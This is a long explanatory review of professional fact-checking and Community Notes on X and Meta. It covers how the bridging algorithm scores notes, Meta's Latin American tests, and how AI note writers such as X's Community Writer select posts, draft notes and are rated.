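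Research has gone furthest beyond newsroom practice in drafting. Interviewees whose first language wasn't English used chatbots to polish or summarise articles they had already researched. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), by contrast, describes a competition entry that uses several cooperating AI agents to write the full fact-checking article and automatically audits its citations. Such an audit would help with part of an editor's job, but someone would still have to judge whether the cited source deserves trust.

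### How much notes depend on fact-checkers

Volunteers and models that check claims also use what professionals have published. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, measured how often notes on X link to fact-checks. From the 1.5 million notes written up to 6 January 2025, they kept 664,000 after removing notes that weren't in English, notes on posts that contributors considered accurate, and notes about advertising and scams. They sorted the links by type using lists of websites, keywords in the addresses and GPT-4.

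At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% for Helpful notes and 1% for Not Helpful ones. An earlier study found that fact-checking sites made up only 1.2% of links, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as news.

Links to fact-checks were more common on some subjects, including health, science and scams. Borenstein and colleagues had GPT-4 classify about 8,000 Helpful notes, half of which linked to a fact-check. It classified 44% of the notes with fact-check links as related to a conspiracy theory or broader narrative, compared with 22% of the others. The sample heavily overrepresented notes with these links, whose overall share was 7%. Adjusting for this suggests that about one in eight Helpful notes on posts related to such theories or narratives links to a fact-check, compared with one in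 20 on other posts.

The paper concludes that successful notes rely "heavily" on professional fact-checking, which is a strong claim given that 93% of Helpful notes don't cite a fact-check. Notes may depend on fact-checks more than the links suggest, because a writer may learn from a fact-check that a claim is false and then cite the original document. They may also depend on them less, because some writers who cited a fact-check would have found another source without it. The figures also don't prove that citing a fact-check makes a note more successful, because fact-checkers tend to choose claims they can settle, and those claims are probably easier to write notes about.

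Models seem to depend on fact-checks more than volunteers do. In the test by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article in nearly half of its answers. All the test claims came from PolitiFact, so the share would be lower for ordinary posts.

If professionals publish fewer fact-checks, the damage will probably start with new claims. Old fact-checks stay online, so volunteers and models can still use them against recurring rumours. For many new claims, a model can find the original statistics or court ruling itself. Fact-checks that require asking someone a question are harder to replace. One interviewee in the study by Warren and colleagues could not verify a figure, so she asked environmental experts whether it was realistic. Borenstein and colleagues predict that cuts to fact-checking will make notes worse, especially on conspiracy theories, but their data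 end before Meta's cuts and can't test that prediction.

### Who pays for fact-checking

Fact-checkers get much of their money from the platforms they check. According to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025), nearly 160 projects, about a third of those active worldwide, were in Meta's programme in early 2025. In the IFCN's survey, Meta supplied an average of 34.3% of organisations' revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% the year before. TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Grants became the largest source, at 46.2%. Only 22.6% of organisations called their finances sustainable, and 38.3% had cut full-time staff during the year.

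Technology companies also fund some of the tools. Full Fact received more than £1 million from Google in 2024, directly or through related funds, and had lost all of that support by October 2025. AI companies haven't replaced that funding. Only 2.9% of the organisations in the IFCN's survey had a formal agreement with an AI company, although 62.8% let AI crawlers copy their websites.

The number of fact-checking projects has fallen only slightly so far. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. During 2025, ten projects started and more than 30 stopped. The Washington Post ended its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, and Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. Nyariki wrote in November 2025 that nearly a third of the IFCN's accredited organisations in the United States had closed,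 but Ryan's US count, which isn't limited to accredited projects, fell only from 65 to 61. The number of projects also doesn't show cuts within them. In the IFCN's survey, the share of organisations covering each listed topic fell in 2025, with climate science down from 75.2% to 55.5%.

### Meta's tests in Latin America

Meta began its tests in Latin America on 9 September 2026, when it started enrolling note contributors. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, Meta will not show notes to the public during the test and has given no date for replacing its fact-checkers with notes. The test covers 16 Spanish-speaking countries but not Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region.

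Fourteen Latin American organisations take part in Meta's fact-checking programme, according to LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checkers in the region. The network welcomed notes as an addition to professional fact-checking, but asked what reliable sources note writers would have if Meta reduced its support for fact-checkers. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, the IFCN said that notes alone were inadequate and that some of the countries chosen for the test were especially risky. Nicaragua, for example, has abolished elections and detains dissidents, and El Salvador and Ecuador have well-documented disinformation networks.

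These groups speak for organisations that stand to lose money, but the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, has raised similar objections. It urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checking (Oversight Board, 2026). The board wants a risk analysis for each country before any launch. It also wants Meta to review how notes have performed in the United States and give researchers access to the data before expanding the programme. As of 10 September, the board was still waiting for Meta's first report on the criteria it would use.

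Replacing fact-checkers would also mean losing the effect of claim matching. Once a fact-checker has rated a post, Meta's systems look for copies and label those too, while each copy needs its own note. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares 49.34 million pieces of content with fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025 with about 50,000 notes in the United States over a year and a half. The European figure includes copies, so the comparison doesn't mean that fact-checkers examined a thousand times as many claims. But people see the copies too, and a single verdict can reach far more people when software applies it automatically. Under the old American programme, a "false" rating also reduced a post's reach, whereas a note does not.

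Mündges also points out that Meta hasn't said how many notes it would need to publish, or how quickly, for the test to count as a success. Nor has it said what result would persuade it to keep paying fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

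## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

X uses a bridging algorithm to choose which notes to show the public, based on agreement between raters who usually disagree. Meta uses the same basic method. The method holds back many bad notes, but it also hides accurate corrections on subjects that split raters along party lines.

### From ratings to a note score

*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm that replaced Twitter's 84% approval requirement, which a large group of like-minded people could meet on their own. The researchers, all at Twitter, wanted notes that inform readers and that people with different politics find helpful. They had no record of the raters' politics, so the algorithm infers each person's viewpoint from past ratings.

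It does this with matrix factorisation, a technique best known from film recommendations. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

**predicted rating = global mean + rater's leniency + note score + (rater factor × note factor)**

- **Global mean:** the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- **Leniency:** how much more generous this rater is than others.
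- **Rater factor and note factor:** the positions of the person and the note on the main line of disagreement, which runs roughly from left to right. If both are on the same side, their product raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers it.
- **Note score:** the support for the note that the other terms don't explain. A note needs a score of about 0.40 to become Helpful, and it must also pass some further checks.

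Community Notes judges the note by its score, which is the same for everyone, rather than by the product of the two factors. A film service would use that product to find films that suit a particular viewer.

The algorithm starts with only a table of who rated which note and how. By January 2025, the table held 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, *Gaming Consensus*, 2026). The algorithm then finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between its predicted ratings and the actual ones. People who keep rating the same notes in the same way end up with similar rater factors.

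For example, suppose the global mean is 0.17, all raters have a leniency of zero, and each rater sits at either −0.5 or +0.5 on the line of disagreement. If everyone at +0.5 rates a note 1 and everyone at −0.5 rates it 0, a note score of 0.33 and a note factor of 1 fit the ratings exactly, because 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden. The table compares this note with two that have broader support.

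| Ratings at −0.5 | Ratings at +0.5 | Note factor | Note score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | Hidden |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | Shown |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | Shown |

Extra supporters on one side don't raise a note's score. If nine people at +0.5 find the note helpful and one person at −0.5 doesn't, the score is still 0.33, even though 90% approval would have satisfied the old rule. But the note needs only a little support from the other side. If everyone at +0.5 finds it helpful, it reaches 0.40 when about one in seven raters at −0.5 does too.

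### Why a few ratings aren't enough

The real calculation is stricter because it includes regularisation, a penalty on large values that keeps each number close to zero unless the ratings support a larger one. The penalty has the most effect on notes with few ratings. In an example with an invented weight, the penalty is five times the square of the note score, counted once per note. If every rating implies a score of 0.83 and the other values stay fixed, the best score for a note with *n* ratings is 0.83 × *n* / (*n* + 5). Four ratings give 0.37, so the note stays hidden even though everyone agrees. Ten ratings give 0.55, and 50 give 0.75.

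The penalties also affect notes that only one side has rated. If everyone at +0.5 finds a note helpful and nobody at −0.5 has rated it, the ratings could reflect either a good note or a partisan one. *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, explains that the algorithm favours the second explanation by penalising the note score more heavily than the factors. With many ratings, this note would score 0.66 and appear if the penalties were equal, but would score 0.37 and stay hidden if the penalty on the note score were five times that on the note factor.

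Twitter was this cautious because it valued precision over recall, according to the Birdwatch paper, which the explainer quotes. Precision is the share of displayed notes that are good, and recall is the share of good notes that are displayed. Twitter accepted that it would miss many good notes in order to show few bad ones.

X runs this model several times on different sets of ratings. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of X's published guide, describes one version for countries where the programme is well established, one for countries where it is newer, and others for particular topics. In the main version, X fits the model, removes raters who haven't shown that they can recognise notes with broad appeal, and fits it again. A note must then meet a higher threshold if an unexpected number of raters tag it as incorrect. X also holds some provisionally Helpful notes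 back to collect more ratings, and has separate safeguards against coordinated rating.

The topic versions may help with a weakness of using a single line of disagreement. In a dispute that has little to do with left and right, one camp may have members at both ends of the line, so a note that only this camp likes could appear to have broad support. A model fitted only to that topic can learn what divides people on it. Selvam and colleagues, most of whom work on Community Notes at X, say its model uses only one line for practical reasons.

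### Agreement and accuracy

The algorithm scores a note from its ratings, without analyzing its text or links, so a high score means only that people with different rating histories found the note helpful. This is evidence of accuracy if raters check the sources or already know the subject. But Wojcik and colleagues point out that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they believe. If people on both sides share a misconception, a note repeating it could still be shown.

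Inaccurate notes appear to be rare, at least in medicine. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues which found that 97% of notes on vaccine misinformation were accurate. Health authorities publish a lot about vaccines, so the result may not apply to breaking news or politics. The study also predates AI note writers.

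ISD's own review covers more subjects but measures quality more loosely. Its analysts read the 50 notes with the most "helpful" ratings from a year of data up to March 2025. Most used neutral language, and more than three quarters were easy to understand and addressed the claim in the post, but only 64% fully met the standard for reliable sources. Since these were the most popular notes, typical ones may well be worse. ISD also found dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated sites such as RT and Sputnik among Helpful notes, though a note can link to such a site to expose it.

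Twitter tested whether the notes inform people, and not only whether people like them. Wojcik and colleagues showed notes to randomly chosen survey participants and asked whether they agreed with the claims in the posts. The notes that the algorithm selected reduced agreement with misleading claims by about as much as journalists' fact-checks had in other large studies. They also did better than notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Birdwatch was still a small American pilot at the time, with 7,544 raters after 45 weeks.

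### Notes without a verdict

Almost 60% of ratings are "helpful", but few notes become visible. Selvam and colleagues found that 88.1% of the 1.85 million notes had the status Needs More Ratings in January 2025, while 7.9% were Helpful and 4.0% Not Helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same shares over the programme's first four years. Only 13.55% of the posts with a proposed note got a Helpful one.

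These figures exaggerate the loss, because many of the hidden notes aren't corrections. Contributors often write a note to argue that a post doesn't need one, and they usually begin it with "NNN" for "note not needed". Mohammadi and colleagues sorted English notes by function and put 104,930 in a category that consists largely of such arguments, compared with 122,226 that correct factual errors. Several contributors may also propose notes on the same post when one would be enough.

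The status "Needs More Ratings" is misleading, because a note can have hundreds of ratings and still carry it. The post with the most notes in the data is Donald Trump's mugshot from August 2023, which has 90 notes, none of them rated Helpful. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that rival notes may divide the raters' attention. However, in the curve they fitted to their data, total ratings grow faster than the number of notes, and each note on a post with ten notes gets about five times as many ratings as a note that is alone on its post. The problem on the most contested posts seems to be disagreement among raters rather than a lack of raters.

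### A false vote count in Los Angeles

A clear example of such a deadlock comes from the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026. Posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count and that Spencer Pratt, the leading conservative candidate, had received none of them. DiResta (2026) explains in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that an automated Associated Press feed had updated the candidates' totals in two groups, one minute apart, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. Poynter also traced the rumour to the delay in the feed.

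The claim was easy to check. The county had published its results, and the Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles reviewed the records and called the claim false. DiResta downloaded the notes and their status histories on 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts making the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said that the claim was false, but none of the 60 had reached Helpful status.

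DiResta concludes that a faction committed to a false claim can in effect veto a basic fact-check. This is probably right, but her data don't fully establish it. The notes had plenty of ratings, and the Social Media Lab's NoteTracker, which separates deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings, classed nearly all of them as "No Consensus". But notes and status histories don't show who voted against the corrections. Some raters may have rejected a note because of its wording or because they preferred another note on the same post. Confirming that raters split along party lines would require comparing each rating with the rater's factor, which is possible with X's public data.

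The same rule kept false notes hidden. Eight of the 60 supported the rumour, and one gave the odds of such a result as "1 in trillions". On a post with 2.9 million views, X's tool for collaborative notes also drafted a note wrongly confirming that a batch had contained no votes for Pratt, apparently because news sites had briefly displayed those numbers. Later versions corrected the error, but a system that published AI drafts immediately would have given the rumour official-looking confirmation.

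AI programs had written 13 of the notes without human help, and these stayed hidden like the rest. Writing notes faster can't solve this problem. A model might find wording or a source that persuades more raters, but the corrections already cited the county's official results, and a prosecutor from the president's own side had publicly rejected the claim.

### Election falsehoods without a note

In October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, looked for posts on X that spread false claims about the US midterm elections. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 13 of the posts carried a note and 93.1% did not, which implies a sample of about 188. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

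NewsGuard described its 93% figure as the share of false claims that went unflagged, but it appears to be a share of posts. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of 27 falsehoods went without notes, which is 85% of the claims. Either figure is bad for X, but neither shows whether posts lacked notes because raters disagreed, because too few of them rated a note, or because nobody wrote one.

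ISD's research shows that posts with false claims can lack a visible note for different reasons. ISD collected 50 widely viewed posts with false or harmful claims about the hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only 10% had a visible note, and about half of the others had proposed notes that never became visible. ISD also collected 50 posts with false claims about the identity of the man who tried to assassinate Trump that July. Just over 20% had a visible note, and fewer than 15% of the rest had a proposed one. Most of the posts without a visible note in this second set lacked one because nobody had written it, a gap that AI note writers could help to fill.

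The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 presidential election and found that X did not display accurate notes that contributors had proposed for 209 of them, or 74%, as Fortune (2024) reported. ISD analysts reviewed the 25 proposed election notes with the most votes and judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two.

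A Washington Post analysis found that 7.4% of the election notes proposed in 2024 were ever shown. The rate for notes on all subjects is about 8%, so the low percentage alone doesn't show that elections are unusually difficult. The studies that first identified a false post and an accurate note are better evidence, although their samples are small and people who already doubted the system chose the posts.

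The notes shown on conspiracy theories tend to concern beliefs with few defenders. ISD found that most were about topics such as a flat earth, the moon landing or weather manipulation. Claims that the 2020 election was stolen, which have far more supporters, were less likely to get a note.

### Meta's notes

Meta also infers viewpoints from past ratings, and its *Community Notes* page describes differences in those ratings as one clue that people see the world differently. For *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026), the publication Indicator looked for notes on posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. It found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X.

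Contributors could have cited AFP's articles once they appeared, so a shortage of evidence is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the old American fact-checking programme. Both sets of figures can be right if contributors write about different posts from those professionals choose, but Meta's figure doesn't show that notes have replaced the old checks.

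The notes that Meta displayed before the midterms support this reading. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 Helpful notes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. Claude Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as being about American politics, and Mantzarlis agreed with 90% of its choices when he checked a sample. Some of these political notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not let its fact-checkers flag, but many gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

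Meta publishes only the notes that pass, whereas X also lets researchers see rejected drafts and individual ratings. DiResta used X's data to tell whether raters had deadlocked over proposed notes or nobody had written any. Nobody outside Meta can do the same for the 97% of Instagram posts without a published note. According to Mantzarlis, the Oversight Board said in March that Meta had promised to publish data comparable to X's, and Meta declined to comment on its plans.

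### What a lower bar would change

A majority vote would publish more notes, but it would give the most power to the people who see the post. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who follow an author are much more likely to rate notes on that author's posts. On a partisan account with millions of followers, a majority of raters might reject every correction or approve a false note about an opponent. Majority voting might not even have helped in Los Angeles, where many of the people who saw the rumour already believed the election was rigged.

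Lowering the threshold without changing the algorithm would let through more good notes and more poor ones. Of the 25 election notes that ISD reviewed, 14 fell short of its standards, so publishing all of them would have shown readers more poor notes than good ones. A wrong note under a true post can do more harm than a missing note, because it discredits accurate information and appears to be backed by people on both sides. This is the best argument for the 0.40 threshold, although none of these studies measured how many more errors X would show at 0.35 or 0.30.

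De la Fuente and colleagues add that people trust notes partly because they rarely appear on the most divisive subjects, and that trust might fall if they appeared there more often. They didn't test this, and trust could also fall if users noticed that obvious falsehoods went uncorrected. Either way, the present rule has a drawback, because a false claim is more likely to avoid a note when its supporters are less willing to accept evidence.

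A platform could keep the high threshold for notes and handle checkable election claims separately. DiResta thinks Twitter would probably have labelled the Los Angeles posts under its 2020 rules, when it checked claims about suspicious ballots against the official count. Many users dismissed those labels as biased, but Twitter did not need agreement from people who believed the rumour to apply them.

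## How AI note writers find posts and draft notes

AI note writers choose posts from lists that X compiles from users' requests and questions. X lets a writer submit more notes a day if raters liked its earlier ones. X's own team runs the largest AI note writer, the Community Writer, which discards about five drafts for every one it submits.

### The entry test

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes both the public interface and the Community Writer. All six authors work on Community Notes for X's parent company. They stopped updating the system from 2 to 29 June 2026 so that their figures would all come from a single version.

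The interface lets a developer's software fetch candidate posts, get a draft scored, submit a note, delete it, and read its status and ratings. According to X's developer guide, an AI writer's note must include a link, and the software must label the post as misleading or not misleading. The R Street Institute found that AI writers had chosen "misleading" every time and attributed this to a limit of the interface, but X's guide lists both options. The more likely reason is that people build these bots to write corrections.

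As CJR pointed out, X can't see how a developer's bot works, so it judges the bot by its notes. A new writer starts in a test mode, in which its notes don't go to raters. X's software then grades the latest 50 notes in three ways:

- At least 95% must have working links.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past ratings and outcomes, scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above a level that 80% of Helpful notes exceed. No more than 30% may score below a level that 95% of Helpful notes exceed.

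None of these three checks tests whether a note is true, so a note that misreads its source could pass them all. Of the 65 accounts that started the test, only five failed, all on ClaimOpinion, and 13 never submitted 50 notes. The other 47 passed, but 15 of them never published a note for raters, and only 19 were still active.

### Four feeds of posts

X sorts candidate posts into four feeds according to how strongly users have signalled that a post may be misleading.

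| Feed | What admits a post | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Share of all posts with a Helpful human note that the feed covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Note requests from several users, with the strongest demand | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | Note requests from several users | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One note request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign of doubt, such as a user asking Grok if the post is true | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

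X also considers how useful a requester's earlier requests were. A post usually enters the XXL feed first and reaches the smaller feeds as more people ask about it.

Every approved writer can use the Small feed. The Large and XL feeds are open to writers with at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% of notes rated Not Helpful. For the XXL feed, a writer's Helpful notes must also outnumber its Not Helpful ones by at least 100 over the last 90 days.

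New writers therefore see posts late. A typical post in the Small feed has probably already received more than half of its early reposts. In the XXL feed, a tenth of the posts arrive within nine minutes. In June, AI writers other than the Community Writer wrote 64% of their notes on posts from the Small feed and 31% on posts from the Large feed.

Even the XXL feed missed about a quarter of the posts on which a person wrote a Helpful note. People can write notes on any post, including posts nobody has asked about.

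### The daily quota

A writer's daily note limit depends mainly on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful ones, divided by all the notes counted. For example, a writer with 30 Helpful notes, 5 Not Helpful and 165 undecided has a hit rate of (30 − 5) / 200 = 12.5%. X calculates the rate over the last 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer's limit doesn't fall because few people saw a post.

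A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows the maximum of 500. Between 10% and 15%, each percentage point adds 30 notes, so the writer in the example gets 125. Above 15%, each point adds 60. (X's developer documentation still lists a limit of 250 submission requests a day, which may be out of date.)

X also keeps writers from growing too fast by capping the daily quota at five times their average daily output over the last 30 days. If the writer in the example wrote only those 200 notes in two weeks and kept that pace all month, its quota would be 71 notes a day instead of 125. The quota drops to five a day if three of a writer's last five decided notes were Not Helpful, and to two a day if eight of the last ten were.

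These rules are stricter than those for human writers. On notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, human writers average 10.4% Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, and the difference gives them a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit only five notes a day.

The quota also discourages writers from taking on partisan claims, because a correct note that deadlocks the raters lowers the hit rate as much as a pointless one. A bot that wrote only about the false vote count in Los Angeles would have had a hit rate of zero at best, which would have limited it to five notes a day and the Small feed, however accurate its notes were. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan expects a low helpfulness rating for the bot he is building at the Poynter Institute to check claims about US politics.

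### How the Community Writer chooses posts

The Community Writer uses the same interface as outside bots and has to meet the same quotas. Its record gives it access to all four feeds, so in June it had tens of thousands of posts a day to choose from.

A small neural network, the Notable Post Model, first filters posts by predicting whether each will get a Helpful note from anyone. It uses the post's views, likes and reposts, the author's followers and past notes, whether the author is a known parody account, and the post's age, language and text. It doesn't check the claim. Many posts drop out because too few people will see them to supply the ten or so ratings a note needs.

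The remaining posts go into queues. The writer starts with the smallest feeds and the highest scores, and takes the newest post in each queue first. If a backlog builds up, new posts still get notes drafted quickly while older ones wait.

The model is trained on past outcomes, so it probably also learns to avoid posts where raters tend not to reach agreement. This saves raters' time, but it may leave some widely believed falsehoods without a draft note.

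### Drafting and checking a note

Two language models then research each post. One is Grok 4.20, and the other is CN Grok, a version that X's team trained further on notes people had found helpful. Both can search the web, open pages and images, and search X for posts, profiles and videos. CN Grok gets short instructions and the sources that users suggested most often when requesting a note. Grok 4.20 gets longer instructions, which tell it to consider whether the post is misleading and whether the error matters enough for readers to want a note.

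Either model can decline to write a note if the post needs no correction or if the model can't find good enough sources. Otherwise, each model produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each. Those two drafts go through a series of checks that Miller and colleagues call rejectors.

One rejector predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares the draft with the writer's 100 latest Helpful notes and its 100 latest notes that raters disliked, and rejects the draft if it repeats a specific mistake.

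A third, for posts with images or video, looks at screenshots of the post and of the full pages the note cites. If a note says a video is old, the cited page must show exactly the same footage. This rule could have stopped the false note that dated MSNBC's new "No Kings" video to 2017, because no page from 2017 could show a protest from 2025. But it can also block correct notes, because a reliable article may describe the original video without showing it, and a site that blocks automated visitors may yield no usable screenshot. The program gives a failed draft a second chance, but the draft must then pass three more queries in a row.

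If drafts from both models pass, the program submits the one from CN Grok. On a random 10% of posts, it can also submit the draft from Grok 4.20. After submission, another model deletes notes whose early ratings suggest they will fail, but the deleted notes still count towards the hit rate.

The program also revisits some posts. If it first handled a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again after another 45 minutes, when there may be more requests and suggested sources. If it has submitted a note that isn't yet Helpful, it drafts a revision after one hour and again after three. A fourth rejector passes the revision only if it differs meaningfully from the original, for example by adding a better source or cutting an unnecessary claim.

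### What happened to 240,000 drafts

The table shows how posts moved through the Community Writer in June 2026. Each figure is a number of posts, but the same post can appear in several rows, so the totals measure attempts rather than distinct posts.

| Route | Posts available | Kept by the post model | With a draft | With a submitted note | With a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
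| Large feed | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL feed | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL feed | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |
| Second attempts | 182,143 | 14,253 | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 |
| Revisions | 37,388 | 36,632 | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 |
| **Total** | | | **239,850** | **40,050** | **3,637** |

About one draft in six led to a submission, and one submission in 11 led to a Helpful note.

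The post model removed the most entries, dropping 70% of those in the four feeds, nearly all from the XL and XXL feeds. The loss is clearest in the XXL feed, where filtering reduced coverage of posts with a Helpful human note from 73.4% to 55.8%. The model therefore discarded about a quarter of the posts in that feed that later received a Helpful note from a person. Readers of those posts still got the human note, and some of the posts may have come back through a smaller feed. The more serious misses are posts that deserved a note but never got one, and these figures don't include them.

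The drafting models declined less often, producing no draft for 29% of the posts in the four feeds that the Community Writer had not already noted. That figure rose from 19% in the Small feed to 34% in the XXL feed, as one would expect if a smaller share of the posts in the larger feeds are misleading.

The rejectors then stopped about 200,000 of the 240,000 drafts. Miller and colleagues don't report how many drafts each rejector stopped, so it's unclear whether the screenshot rule, for instance, blocks many good notes. The rejectors were stricter where demand was weaker, passing 28% of drafts from the Small feed and 12% from the XXL feed. This kept the Helpful rate of submitted notes about the same in both.

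Raters never saw the rejected drafts, so nobody knows how many would have become Helpful. If 2% had, that would be about 4,000 notes, more than the Community Writer's total of Helpful notes. The real loss would be smaller, since many drafts were for the same posts. Submitting every draft would also have given raters six times as many of the Community Writer's notes to read, when they were already struggling to keep up.

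Revisions were the least likely drafts to become Helpful. The Community Writer drafted about 460 revisions for every one that became Helpful, compared with 34 drafts per Helpful note in the Small feed and 81 in the XXL feed.

### A simpler design from outside X

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) describe an AI note writer they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, all in English because X offered AI writers only English posts at the time.

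The program first collects the post's text, images and date, along with any post it quotes or replies to. The date can prevent some errors. CJR found an early AI note that placed a September 2025 incident "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", apparently because the model lacked information about his second term.

Next, the small model Grok-4-fast looks up the author and reads the replies to check whether people are taking the post as a joke. It then searches the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include outlets from the left, centre and right, and returns a list of links with a short description of each. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reads the list and either writes a note, decides that none is needed, or concludes that there isn't enough evidence. It is instructed not to write if unsure. It drafts any note from the same list, and the program then checks the link, the length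 and the ClaimOpinion score.

Separating these steps lets the researchers see whether a bad note came from poor evidence or poor writing. But GPT-5-mini works from Grok's descriptions of the sources. If Grok misdescribes a page, the later checks probably won't catch the error, because they test whether the link works and how the note reads. The Community Writer's screenshot check compares the note with the cited page itself, but only for posts with images or video.

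Li and Bakker also tracked the posts that their AI writer skipped. It classified 29.0% of posts as needing no note and another 6.9% as lacking sufficient evidence. People later wrote a Helpful note on 7.8% of the first group and 12.2% of the second. These missed posts made up about 3% of all posts. This is a modest loss, although some of the other skipped posts may have deserved notes that never got enough support.

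The AI writer seems to have made some of its "not enough evidence" decisions because it lacked tools. People went on to write notes on 94% of the sports posts that received this decision and 73% of the posts about AI-generated content, but only 33% of the political ones. The AI writer had no reverse image search or detector for AI-generated images, and Li and Bakker suggest adding both.

### What it costs to run a writer

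Li and Bakker's writer uses a language model for three main steps in each note. The Community Writer can run a model up to 34 times on one post, with six runs to write drafts and up to 14 runs of the rejectors on each of the two best drafts. X's parent company makes the Grok models, while outside builders must pay for access to a model. Li and Bakker's budget for these fees determined how many notes their study could include.

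The bot that wrote the first AI note shown on X searched with Perplexity, a research tool, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the note and check that the linked page supported it. The technology investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation funded the bot, and Young doubts in *World's First AI Community Note* that his team would have built it without their money.

Young's team added more filters after the bot produced too many poor notes. The bot often declared that something had not happened after seeing only a few search results. When rumours spread that Trump had died, for example, its instructions told it to write that Reuters had reported him golfing on 29 August 2025, rather than to call the rumours false. A note that states only what a source reports is easier to support.

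Mahadevan saves money by having his bot use a cheap model first. Claude Haiku discards posts that aren't about US politics, and the more expensive Claude Opus writes a note only if a search has found a fact-check or primary source that directly addresses the claim. The program adds links from the search results and drops any note in which Opus has written a web address, because an earlier version made up some addresses. The bot was still in test mode when Mahadevan described it, and he asks readers of his page for donations because "tokens are expensive".

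DiResta describes running her election bot as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". She says X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Outsiders can't easily copy CN Grok because X's terms forbid using content from X to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model.

None of this gives a cost per note. Miller and colleagues did not include operating costs when they compared writers. The R Street Institute estimated that AI notes replaced between $577,000 and $3.4 million of professional labour over seven months, but that is the value of the work, not the cost of running the bots. The range also appears to count all 31,464 notes, at 20 minutes to two hours each, although only 5,673 (18%) became Helpful and were seen by readers. Counting only those notes would reduce the range to between about $104,000 and $625,000.

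## How AI-written notes compare with human ones

On average, raters on X like AI-written notes slightly more than human ones. Studies disagree about which kind is more likely to reach readers, mostly because they count different notes on different posts. Nobody appears to have published an independent check of whether AI notes are accurate.

### Ratings on the same posts

The most careful comparison is the field study by Li and Bakker, who tested an AI note writer they had built. Both had also worked with X's team on the 2025 proposal to admit AI writers, so they had reasons to hope for a good result. But X's ordinary contributors rated the notes, and other researchers can check the analysis because the notes and ratings are public.

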